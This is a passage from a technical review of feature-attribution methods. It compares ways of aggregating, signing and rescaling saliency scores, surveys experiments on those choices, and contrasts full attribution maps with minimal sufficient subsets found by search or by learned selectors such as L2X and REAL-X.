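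Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested these choices on classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They planted made-up tokens in some of the training texts so that a single token or a pair of tokens determined the label. The trained classifiers labelled almost every text with planted tokens correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, so a good score should rank them at the top. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range over nine combinations of data set and shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

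| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

For BERT, the norms were almost perfect and the dot product was poor, but for the LSTM, the dot product did better than the norms in seven of the nine cases. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. They blame the mean for the poor result of another study, which used it on BERT and found planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Each of their own results comes from a single training run, and the test only measures whether a score finds the important tokens, not whether it gets the direction of their influence right, which a norm doesn't represent.

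The derivatives for a pixel's colour channels also have to be combined into one score. If they are 2, −3 and 0.5, their mean is −0.17, the largest is 2, the largest absolute value is 3 and the root mean square is 2.1. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared these four options for networks that detect damaged barley grains. No option was best for every attribution method. On one of two measures, the root mean square agreed best overall with a person's markings of the damage, but this is evidence only of plausibility. They recommend first choosing the option whose meaning fits the purpose, then looking for an attribution method that works well with it.

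#### From tokens to words and passages

Users usually want scores for words, sentences or form fields. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt-debugging tool that adds up the token scores in each segment and adjusts the colours to the new range. In one example, a model recommends quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. The sentence scores point to one of the prompt's sample answers, about a customer who dislikes onions. The sample correctly notes that onion soup contains onions but recommends it anyway, probably because of a copying error. A developer could easily miss this in a display of several hundred separate token scores.

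Summing token scores favours long features. A paragraph of 40 tokens that score 0.1 each gets a total of 4, more than the 3 for a phrase of three tokens that score 1 each. The problem is worse with norms, which are never negative, so every extra token raises the total. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look too important, but they did not find this a major problem in informal use.

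The mean avoids this bias. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) uses it to compare the instructions in a prompt with the text they apply to. In the example, the paragraph's mean is 0.1 and the phrase's is 1. But adding seven zero-scoring filler words to the phrase would lower its mean to 0.3 without changing how much it contributed. The sum is therefore the right measure of how much a passage contributed, and the mean is the right measure of how concentrated its evidence is.

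*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, corrects for a region's size by comparing its share of the scores with its share of the area. If a lesion covers 2 per cent of the breast and gets 10 per cent of the total score, its score per pixel is about 5.4 times that of the surrounding tissue. If every pixel had the same score, this ratio would be 1 for a lesion of any size, but the lesion's raw share of the total would still grow with its area.

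Comparing scores across language models is also difficult because each model splits text into tokens in its own way. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) needed scores for the same words from 239 models. They spread each token's dot product evenly over its characters, then added up the characters in each word, counting a space as part of the word before it. If a model treats "New York" as a single token with a score of 0.8, each of the eight characters, including the space, gets 0.1, so "New" and "York" get 0.4 each. The total stays the same, but the even split within a token is an assumption.

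### Keeping or discarding the sign

The meaning of a negative score depends on the method. With a plain gradient, it means increasing the feature would lower the output. A dog's black nose is evidence for "dog", but its gradient may well be negative because brightening the nose would make the picture less dog-like. Taking the absolute value is therefore reasonable for plain gradients of images. With a contribution method such as Integrated Gradients, a negative score means the feature lowered the output compared with the baseline, so taking the absolute value would make evidence against the prediction look like evidence for it.

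Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so benchmarks that compare it with other methods also have to decide how to handle the others' negative scores. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only the positive scores, while Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values. For the scores (4, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.5), keeping only positive scores makes the first and third features the most important, while taking absolute values makes it the first and second. A test that removes the top two features would remove different features in each case, so the benchmarks may rank the same methods differently for this reason alone. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), whose models predict a quantity from a brain scan, also takes absolute values, but to measure how strongly a region matters regardless of the direction of its effect.

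The order of the steps matters too. If a word consists of two tokens with scores 3 and −2.5, adding them gives 0.5. Discarding negative scores first gives 3, and taking absolute values first gives 5.5. Discarding negative scores first can also make noise look like evidence. In a patch of 100 pixels where half score 1 and half score −1, the scores sum to 0, but the positive ones alone sum to 50, and a larger patch of the same noise would score even higher.

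Averaging one feature's scores over many inputs requires similar care. A feature that scores 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 2. The average score describes the feature's net effect, while the average absolute score describes how much the model uses it.

### Rescaling the scores

The table applies the common schemes to the same five scores.

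| Scheme | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the signed sum, 2 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values, 9 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Divide by the largest absolute value, 4 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Min-max scaling | 1.00 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Min-max scaling of absolute values | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
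| Positive part divided by its sum, 5.5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Dividing by the signed sum gives shares that add up to 100 per cent, but the first feature's share is 200 per cent because positive and negative scores partly cancel. If the second score were −4.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the first share 4,000 per cent. If it were −5.5, the sum would be −0.5, and every share would have the opposite sign to its score. A complete method's scores are already in the units of the model's output, so it is often better to leave them as they are.

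Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids these problems and keeps the signs. Each score becomes the feature's share of the total influence, for or against. These shares shrink as the number of features grows, so a share of 5 per cent is small in a five-word sentence but very large in an image of 50,176 pixels. They also no longer show the net effect in the model's own units. Dividing by the largest absolute value doesn't depend on the number of features, but a single extreme score sets the scale for all the others.

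*Min-max scaling* subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes it as widely used. It is misleading with signed scores because zero no longer marks a feature that had no effect. If the scores run from −3 to 4, for example, a feature with a score of zero ends up at 3/7, or 0.43. On a heatmap, that feature would have a medium colour, while the feature that counted most strongly against the prediction would look blank.

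Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before min-max scaling, so strong negative scores stay strong. However, the scaling always turns the smallest absolute score into zero, so the last two features in the table score zero even though each had an effect of 0.5. The error is usually negligible in a photograph, where some pixel almost always has a score near zero, but it can matter in a form with five fields.

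*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) keeps the positive part of each Grad-CAM map and divides it by its sum. The resulting shares add up to 1, which makes it easy to calculate how much of the supporting evidence lies in a region. But this discards the −3, so a reader can't tell whether the evidence against the prediction was negligible or almost as strong as the evidence for it.

Softmax also produces positive numbers that add up to 1, but they depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all five scores by 10 would keep their proportions the same but lower the first feature's softmax share from 92 to 28 per cent. The other schemes in the table would give unchanged results. Softmax also gives the −3 the smallest share, so a strong influence against the prediction looks weaker than no influence.

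Statisticians often standardise data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but this also moves zero. The mean of the five scores is 0.4, so a score of 0.2 would become negative. A version that is less sensitive to outliers subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle half of the scores. The median here is 0.5, so the fourth feature would get zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides by the root mean square without subtracting anything, because zero means "no contribution" in all the methods it compares. The root mean square of the five scores is 2.3, which gives 1.74, −1.30, 0.43, 0.22 and −0.22.

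Rescaling doesn't matter if the user needs only the order of the features, because dividing by a positive number, min-max scaling, standardising and softmax all preserve the order of signed scores. Taking absolute values or discarding negatives can change the order, and therefore the result of a removal test that uses only the order. Some other tests depend on the scale. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* rescales each map because some of its tests use fixed thresholds or fixed amounts of noise.

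#### Clipping extreme scores

Suppose ten pixels of a photograph score 50 and all the others score between 0 and 1. Dividing every score by the maximum puts almost the entire map below 0.02, so it looks blank. A common remedy is to divide by the 99th percentile of the absolute scores instead and clip the results at 1. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* scales and clips its maps this way, after blurring them slightly so that scores just outside the correct brain region still count.

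Clipping makes the ordinary scores visible but hides differences among the strongest. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1 per cent is about 500 pixels, and all of them get the same colour, whether they scored 1 or 50. Clipping also fails on very sparse maps, because if fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels have a nonzero score, the 99th percentile is zero and the scores can't be divided by it.

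The choice has a large effect on what people see. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) point out in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that when people compare maps of predicted gaze on a picture by eye, they judge by the highest values and the contrast, and don't notice small values. The same presumably applies to attribution maps, so a figure that compares two methods should show how each map was scaled. Otherwise, readers may be judging the contrast setting instead of the methods.

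### One scale per input or one for the whole data set

Each scheme in the table uses only one input's scores. Suppose a second input has scores a hundred times smaller: (0.04, −0.03, 0.01, 0.005, −0.005). Dividing each input's scores by their largest absolute value produces identical heatmaps, so an input on which nothing mattered appears to have strong evidence.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) illustrates the problem using one image full of bananas and another with none. Scaling each map separately can weaken the bananas in the first image and amplify faint traces in the second, until the two explanations look similar. The paper's remedy is "collective" normalisation, which sets the scale from the scores of many natural images. Tětková and colleagues also use a shared scale in their figures, dividing all of a method's maps by the 99th percentile over the whole set. In the example with two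 inputs, dividing both by 4 leaves the first at full strength and reduces the largest score of the second to 0.01.

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes. Their maps show where a network detects a given concept, rather than what contributed to its output, but the scaling problem is the same. They trained a network on images with small added tags, then tested it on 200 images with each tag and 200 without. One version of the maps used min-max scaling for each image. For the other, they calculated fixed limits from typical high values in example images with the tag and in images without it, and clipped anything outside those limits to 0 or 1. The error in the table compares each map with the tag's true position, weighting the areas inside and outside the tag equally.

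| Tag | Scaling | Error on images with the tag | Average map value on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Per image | 0.042 | 0.441 |
| C | Fixed limits | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| T | Per image | 0.045 | 0.267 |
| T | Fixed limits | 0.043 | 0.001 |

On images that contained the tag, the two versions did about equally well. On images without the tag, scaling per image produced maps with average values of 0.44 and 0.27, although there was nothing to find. A study that tested only images with the tag would have missed this problem. How the limits were set also mattered. When De Santis and colleagues calculated them from the plain average of each example map, the average values on images without the tag rose to 0.034 and 0.017, and the errors on images with the tag roughly doubled.

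Each attribution score is a feature's share multiplied by the strength of the class. The share is the feature's positive score divided by the sum of all positive scores. The strength is the rise in the class's logit from the baseline, divided by the largest rise for any class. If the logit for "golf ball" rises by 6 and the largest rise is 8, the scores for "golf ball" sum to 0.75. A class with a relatively small rise therefore gets low scores for every feature. But the scores for the class with the largest rise always sum to 1, even if that rise is tiny, so this method corrects comparisons between classes better than comparisons between images.

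A common scale also requires a suitable target output. Log-odds or logit differences work better here than probabilities, whose gradients vanish when the model is confident and would make the inputs with the most confident predictions look blank. Even then, one input with very large scores can make all the others look blank, and the scores will change if the user chooses a different reference set. Scaling an input separately is still useful for examining it closely, provided that the map also shows the largest score in the model's own units.

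### Experiments that compared the schemes

The clearest evidence for discarding negative scores comes from *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026), which uses attribution scores to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. In a 1999 experiment, people who saw a boy, a cake and some toys looked at the cake when they heard "the boy will eat", before the speaker mentioned it. After "the boy will move", they had less reason to look at it, because the boy could move any of the objects.

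Shankar and colleagues applied a method related to Integrated Gradients to four versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The method scores every pair of a word and an image patch. They added up the scores for the words heard so far, rescaled them, and calculated how far the target object's score exceeded the average of the other objects' scores. They tested whether this lead was larger after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move", using 18 images with two sentences each.

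| Treatment of the scores | Models with a significant effect before the object was named |
|---|---|
| Negative scores set to zero | 4 of 4 |
| All scores shifted so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 |

Softmax compressed the scores so much that the estimated effects were only 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 when negative scores were set to zero. Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. The weaker conclusion is safer, because even an accurate negative score could be useless here. People look at things that fit what they hear, and there is no reason for their gaze to reflect how badly a lamp fits the word "eat". The researchers compared the four treatments on the same 18 images they used for their main result, so the best treatment's advantage may be partly luck.

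#### Averaging several methods

Combining maps from different methods requires rescaling, because their scores may differ by orders of magnitude. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, averaged seven methods on 2,000 photographs. Without rescaling, one method with large scores dominated the average. They compared four rescaling schemes using two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to a noise image in order of importance, and the class probability should rise quickly. The deletion test replaces the most important pixels with noise, and the probability should fall quickly.

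Min-max scaling did best on the insertion test, and dividing by the L1 or L2 norm did best on the deletion test. Standardising came close to the best on both, so Mahlau and Nolde recommend it as a compromise. The deletion result is weak evidence because they describe the differences on these photographs as very small.

Both tests depend only on how the averaged map ranks the pixels. Subtracting a constant from one method's map lowers every pixel of the average by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The schemes therefore differ only in the number they divide each map by, which sets that method's weight in the average. Min-max scaling divides by the range, which gives a smooth Grad-CAM map with many high values more influence than a map with a few bright pixels. Dividing by the L1 norm reduces the smooth map's influence, because its scores have a larger sum.

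*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) reports results that fit this account. It averaged twelve methods and calculated the scaling statistics over the whole data set rather than for each image. In the table, the first column is a removal test, the second is the share of images whose highest-scored pixel was on the object, and the third is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Lower is better in the first and third columns.

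| Scaling before averaging | Removal test | Peak on the object | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.023 | 0.79 | 0.325 |
| Divide by the standard deviation only | 0.023 | 0.79 | 0.314 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | 0.061 | 0.70 | 1.064 |

Subtracting the mean did not change the two results that depend on pixel order. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that it can change the sign of a score, so leaving it out is preferable. The scheme designed to resist outliers did worst in all three columns. They attribute its instability to the median and the interquartile range, which do not vary smoothly. Dividing by the interquartile range may also have contributed, because the range is tiny for a map whose scores are mostly near zero, and dividing by it can give that map too much weight in the average.

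Tětková and colleagues discard the sizes of the scores and keep only the order of the pixels in each map. They assign each pixel a value from a standard normal distribution according to its rank, then average the maps. For the five scores above, evenly spaced ranks would give 1.28, −1.28, 0.52, 0 and −0.52. No method can dominate the average through large scores, but a map of pure noise gets the same range of values as a map with clear evidence. The average beat every individual method on some measures, but in the overall ranking it came only ninth of 14 for one kind of grain damage and seventh for the other. The researchers think missing results for some measures may explain these rankings.

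The table matches each purpose to a scheme.

| Purpose | Sign | Scale | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of one input | Keep it for contribution scores, with different colours on either side of zero; take absolute values for plain image gradients | Divide by the largest absolute value, or by the 99th percentile with clipping for images | Weak evidence looks strong unless the map states the largest score |
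| Ranking the features of one input | Keep it to find support for the prediction; take absolute values to find any strong influence | None needed | Taking absolute values puts evidence against the prediction near the top |
| Comparison across inputs | Keep it | Leave complete scores in the model's own units, or divide all inputs by one number from the whole data set | Probability gradients make confident predictions look empty |
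| Averaging several methods | Keep it if every method has signs; otherwise use the positive part of each | Divide each method's scores by their root mean square over the data set | The divisor decides how much each method counts |

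## Full maps compared with selected subsets

Scaling changes how a full map looks, but the map still covers every feature. A selected subset leaves out most of that information, but anyone with access to the model can test the claim that the selected features are enough for the prediction. A full map and a subset can differ on which features matter even when both are correct.

### What makes a subset sufficient and minimal

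Let m be the model, x the input and S a set of its features. Write x_S for the input with an uninformative value in place of every feature outside S. Camburu and colleagues define S as a *minimal sufficient subset* if

m(x_S) = m(x), and m(x_T) ≠ m(x) for every proper subset T of S.

The first condition makes S sufficient, and the second rules out unnecessary features. Exact equality is often too strict for a neural network, so Carter and colleagues only require the output for x_S to reach a threshold τ, such as the 95 per cent on the film-review website.

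The definition does not specify what should replace the missing features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency. For *baseline* sufficiency, the missing features take fixed values, such as zeros or a mask token. For *probabilistic* sufficiency, they take random values, and the prediction must stay the same with at least a chosen probability. For *robust* sufficiency, the prediction must stay the same for all values of the missing features within a certain distance of the originals.

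"Minimal" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the smallest sufficient set or one from which no feature can be dropped. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a linear model, and the threshold τ is 3. The first feature alone is the smallest sufficient set, but the other two together are also minimal in the second sense, because dropping either leaves only 2. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set for a neural network is NP-complete under baseline sufficiency, so no known method is fast in general. The problem is believed to be harder still for the other two kinds of sufficiency, and even getting close to the smallest size is intractable.

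Many practical methods therefore find only a set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. *DD-CAM* (2026), a method for image models, calls such a set "1-minimal". A 1-minimal set can still contain a smaller sufficient set. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Good, not bad" a score of 0.9, and τ is 0.8. The score falls to 0.4 without "not", 0.2 without "bad", and 0.3 without "good", so the three words form a 1-minimal set. Yet "good" alone might score 0.9, because "not" and "bad" lower the score only when one appears without the other.

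*MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, excludes such cases by assuming that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains features. This assumption always holds for robust sufficiency, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible changes. For baseline sufficiency, whether it holds depends on the model, and negation easily violates it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that for probabilistic sufficiency, even finding a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset is hard for neural networks.

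Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, each only if a verifier can prove that the prediction will not change. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), networks that add up a separate function of each feature allow a search for the smallest set, with a number of checks proportional to the number of features. Ordinary networks do not allow this shortcut because their features interact.

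### Searching a trained model

Carter and colleagues call their subsets *sufficient input subsets* and find them by working backwards from the whole input:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn by replacing it with its average value in the data, and run the model each time.
2. Permanently mask the feature whose absence lowers the output least, and return to step 1 until no features remain.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the subset.
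4. Mask that subset and search the other features for another one. Stop when the features that are left no longer reach τ.

For "Slow start but a superb, moving film", the search masks "slow" first, because masking it raises the logit. It then masks the neutral words, followed by "moving" and finally "superb". Restoring "superb" and "moving" is enough to pass the threshold. The other words cannot reach it on their own, so there is only one subset.

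Step 2 continues after the output first falls below τ, because the output may rise back to τ as more features are removed. For the input "Good, not bad", stopping early would return all three words, while continuing shows that "good" alone is enough. Working backwards also helps capture interactions, because it tests each feature alongside the others still present. If the average input already reaches τ, the method returns nothing, because no feature is needed to explain a default decision.

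The search is slow. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit, one elimination takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs of the model, although many can run in parallel.

On beer reviews with a positive prediction for aroma, Carter and colleagues compared these subsets with equally long lists of the words that Integrated Gradients scored highest. The lists often fell far short of the threshold, and lists extended until they reached it were significantly longer than the subsets. This is partly because the search optimises sufficiency and Integrated Gradients does not. Better evidence comes from 422 data sets on protein-DNA binding, where the subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the lists did, even though the search had no access to those patterns.

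*Anchors*, a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, looks for a rule instead, such as "the review contains 'superb' and 'moving'". It samples inputs that satisfy the rule but differ elsewhere, and accepts the rule if the model nearly always gives the same prediction. Such a rule is probabilistically sufficient. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the search for it as heuristic local search. An advantage of the rule is that it also applies to other inputs. But when Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors on film reviews, it failed to finish within ten minutes for 20 per cent of them.

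### Training a network to choose the features

A *learned selector* is a second network that avoids the search by reading the whole input and choosing features in a single forward pass. The best-known examples, L2X and INVASE, train the selector together with a *predictor* that sees only the chosen features. The selector and predictor both learn to maximise the predictor's log-probability for the right answer. L2X limits the number of features, while INVASE subtracts a penalty for each feature chosen.

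*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X and compared it with five other methods, including the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and LIME, on four artificial data sets where the relevant features were known. L2X did best on two data sets and was among the best on the others, and it was the fastest method once trained. But Covert and colleagues point out that L2X's predictor is in effect a surrogate for the original model, so a subset may be enough for the predictor but not for the model.

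#### Hiding the answer in the choice

A more serious objection is that the choice of features can itself encode the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Given only that pixel, the predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that saw every pixel. The value of one pixel does not contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

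Training rewards the selector for encoding the class in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, an optimal selector with a penalty on the number of selected features never needs more than one feature per input. The same problem affects the rationales that Lei and colleagues extracted from beer reviews. Their encoder received only the selected words, but the choice of words could still carry information about the rest of the review.

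Selectors can also omit a feature that determines which others matter. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, a heart scan may be the most relevant evidence. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more relevant. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the right test, and the predictor can infer the level from that choice. The explanation then leaves out troponin, although it matters for every patient.

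To detect hidden codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly masked pixels. A random mask contains no information about the digit, so the evaluator cannot learn the code. They also proposed REAL-X, which trains its predictor the same way.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
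| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy of 11.4 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. On artificial data in which one feature determines which of two rules applies, REAL-X always selected that feature, whereas L2X did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections on chest X-rays well ahead of those from the other methods, though this is evidence only that the selections look plausible.

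Camburu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of a selector that chooses "very" when a review contains "very good" and "not" when it contains "not good". The predictor learns to treat these words as praise and criticism, so "good" never appears in the explanation. A simple check is to run the selected words through the whole system again. The input "very" doesn't contain "very good", so the prediction changes, which exposes the problem. Checking whether the selection is minimal is harder, because any subset of the selected features might be enough.

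#### A model that explains itself

Bassan and colleagues train the model to select the subset itself. In *sufficient subset training*, a network outputs a prediction and, for each feature, a number between 0 and 1. Features above 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside the subset altered. The loss is the sum of penalties for wrong predictions, for predictions that change on the second pass, and for larger subsets.

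The table compares the method with searches on conventionally trained networks. It shows the average share of the image in the subset and how often the subset met the robust sufficiency criterion. Gradient search is an optimisation method for images.

| Method | Digits: size | Digits: sufficient | ImageNet photographs: size | ImageNet photographs: sufficient | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
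| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4% | 99.3% | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

The new method is far faster, but its subsets are not consistently better. On photographs, they were much smaller than those from Anchors but less often sufficient. On film reviews, with a mask token as the baseline, they contained 29 per cent of the words and were sufficient 98.1 per cent of the time, about the same as sufficient input subsets (23 and 97.9 per cent). On pairs of sentences that may imply or contradict each other, they were sufficient much more often (95.9 against 49.3 per cent) but contained 39 per cent of the words instead of 13.

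Training takes at least twice as much computation. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on photographs and by less than one point on text. The method also explains only the network it has trained, so it cannot explain a model already in use.

The objection about hidden codes also applies to it, because the same network chooses the features and learns to classify what is left. Putting the subset through the network again would not reveal the problem, since the network was trained to classify such subsets correctly. A separate evaluator like the one for L2X would be more informative.

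### A review with two correct explanations

Camburu and colleagues use a simple model whose rules are fully known to show how a map and a subset can differ. The model scores a film review by the first of four rules that applies: 0.9 if the review contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 otherwise.

The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {"good", "very"}, because those words trigger the first rule. The table shows how much each of the three words raises the score when they are added in each possible order, and a word's Shapley value is the average of these increases. The averages are rounded so that they add up to 0.9.

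| Order of adding | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.116 |

"Nice" has three times the Shapley value of "very" but is not in the subset. Both explanations are right, because the model did not need "nice" for this review, but if "good" had been missing, "nice" would have kept the model's score at 0.7, while "very" would have had no effect. Camburu calls the subset a *pointwise* explanation, because it concerns only the review as written. The Shapley values average over versions of the review with words missing, so Camburu calls them a *neighbourhood* explanation. Which explanation is better depends on the question, as with min(x₁,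 x₂).

These are Shapley values, not gradient scores, and a list of rules has no gradient. But a formula can imitate the rules. Let n, v and g equal 1 if "nice", "very" and "good" are present and 0 if they are absent. Then

f = 0.7n + 0.6g − 0.6ng + 0.3vg − 0.1nvg

gives the right score for all eight combinations and also has slopes between them. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same three numbers as the Shapley values. The plain gradient at the full review is 0.2 for "good", 0.2 for "very" and 0 for "nice", so it picks out the minimal subset.

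A neural network's outputs at the combinations don't determine its outputs between them, so neither match is guaranteed in practice. Full maps still don't all measure the same thing. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature at the review itself, while Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along the path from the baseline to the review.

### What each form hides

*Redundancy.* The same model gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7, with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A different model that added these two values would have the same map but would reach 0.7 only with both words. The minimal subset, {"nice"}, shows that "good" is redundant in the first model.

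Redundant features can also change the scores of the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a data set in which one column is an exact copy of another. Suppose the output is 6 if features A and B are both known and 0 otherwise. Each gets a Shapley value of 3. If C is added as a copy of B, so that knowing A and either copy is enough, A's value rises to 4, and B and C get 1 each. The model's predictions are the same, but A now looks four times as important as B. An auditor could therefore reach a different conclusion about a sensitive feature depending on whether its copy is included.

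Another model by Camburu and colleagues adds up the scores for each aspect of a beer. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", appearance scores 1, smell 0.6 and taste −0.6, for a total of 1. The minimal subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which omits both the good smell and the bad taste. The Shapley map includes them, giving 0.40 to "good" and −0.23 to "bad", but these values don't show that the two aspects cancel exactly. The map also gives "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all aspects alike.

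*Several equally good subsets.* A third model scores taste only and gives "Tastes good, refreshing" 0.6. Either adjective is enough, so there are two minimal subsets, {"tastes", "good"} and {"tastes", "refreshing"}. L2X and INVASE return only one subset. The sufficient input subsets method also returns only one here, because its subsets cannot overlap and both of these contain "tastes". The Shapley map gives 0.4 to "tastes" and 0.1 to each adjective, which shows that the adjectives are equal but not that either is enough without the other. A formula like the one above would have a gradient of zero for both adjectives, because removing either one alone doesn't change the score.

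*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives an example where this matters more. A network classifies a loan applicant as high risk. If the features do not influence one another, any two of three facts are enough for that classification: high expenses, unsecured credit and the lack of a high income. A method that returns one subset might name only the expenses and the unsecured credit, so the applicant would not learn that income counted just as much.

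Full maps and selected subsets can both go wrong when a model responds oddly to text with missing words. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that scores a beer's smell using the adjectives closest to the word "smell". In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it uses only "peculiar". But when "tastes" is missing, the model attaches "horrible" to "smell", so "horrible" gets a Shapley value of −0.14, about the same as the −0.13 for "peculiar". The minimal subset, {"peculiar", "smell"}, is correct in this case.

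Minimal subsets can also mislead where a full map does not. When a model scores taste in "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", "tastes" forms a minimal subset with either "amazing", although the model used only the first. The map gives the first "amazing" 0.42 and the second 0.08. The plain gradient avoids this kind of error because it never removes a word, but it misses redundant features for the same reason.

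### Cutting a map down to a subset

Three common methods turn a map into a list. *Top-k* keeps the k highest scores, a *threshold* keeps every score above a fixed value, and a *share* keeps the highest scores until they make up, say, 80 per cent of the sum of absolute scores. A threshold lets the length of the list vary with the scores, but the result depends on their scale. A share avoids this dependence but produces long lists when the total is spread over many features.

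For "nice, in fact, it was very good", all three ways of selecting words by score can fail. The top two words, "good" and "nice", are also the only ones that score above 0.2, and they make up 87 per cent of the total. But the model's output for those two words alone is 0.7, not 0.9, so they are not sufficient. Requiring a 90 per cent share adds "very", which makes the subset sufficient but no longer minimal.

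A subset chosen to cover a given share of the total absolute score can also include evidence against the prediction, because absolute scores ignore sign. For "Slow start but a superb, moving film", a share of 90 per cent would add "slow".

Selecting the highest-scoring features fails most predictably when features are redundant. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) proves that if several features are copies of one another and only the largest counts, Integrated Gradients gives them equal scores. Suppose the output is 9 × max(w₁, w₂, w₃) + 2w₄, where each w is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the maximum is smoothed to remove its kinks, the scores are 3, 3, 3 and 2. The two highest-scoring features are both copies and together give an output of 9, while one copy and the fourth feature would give 11.

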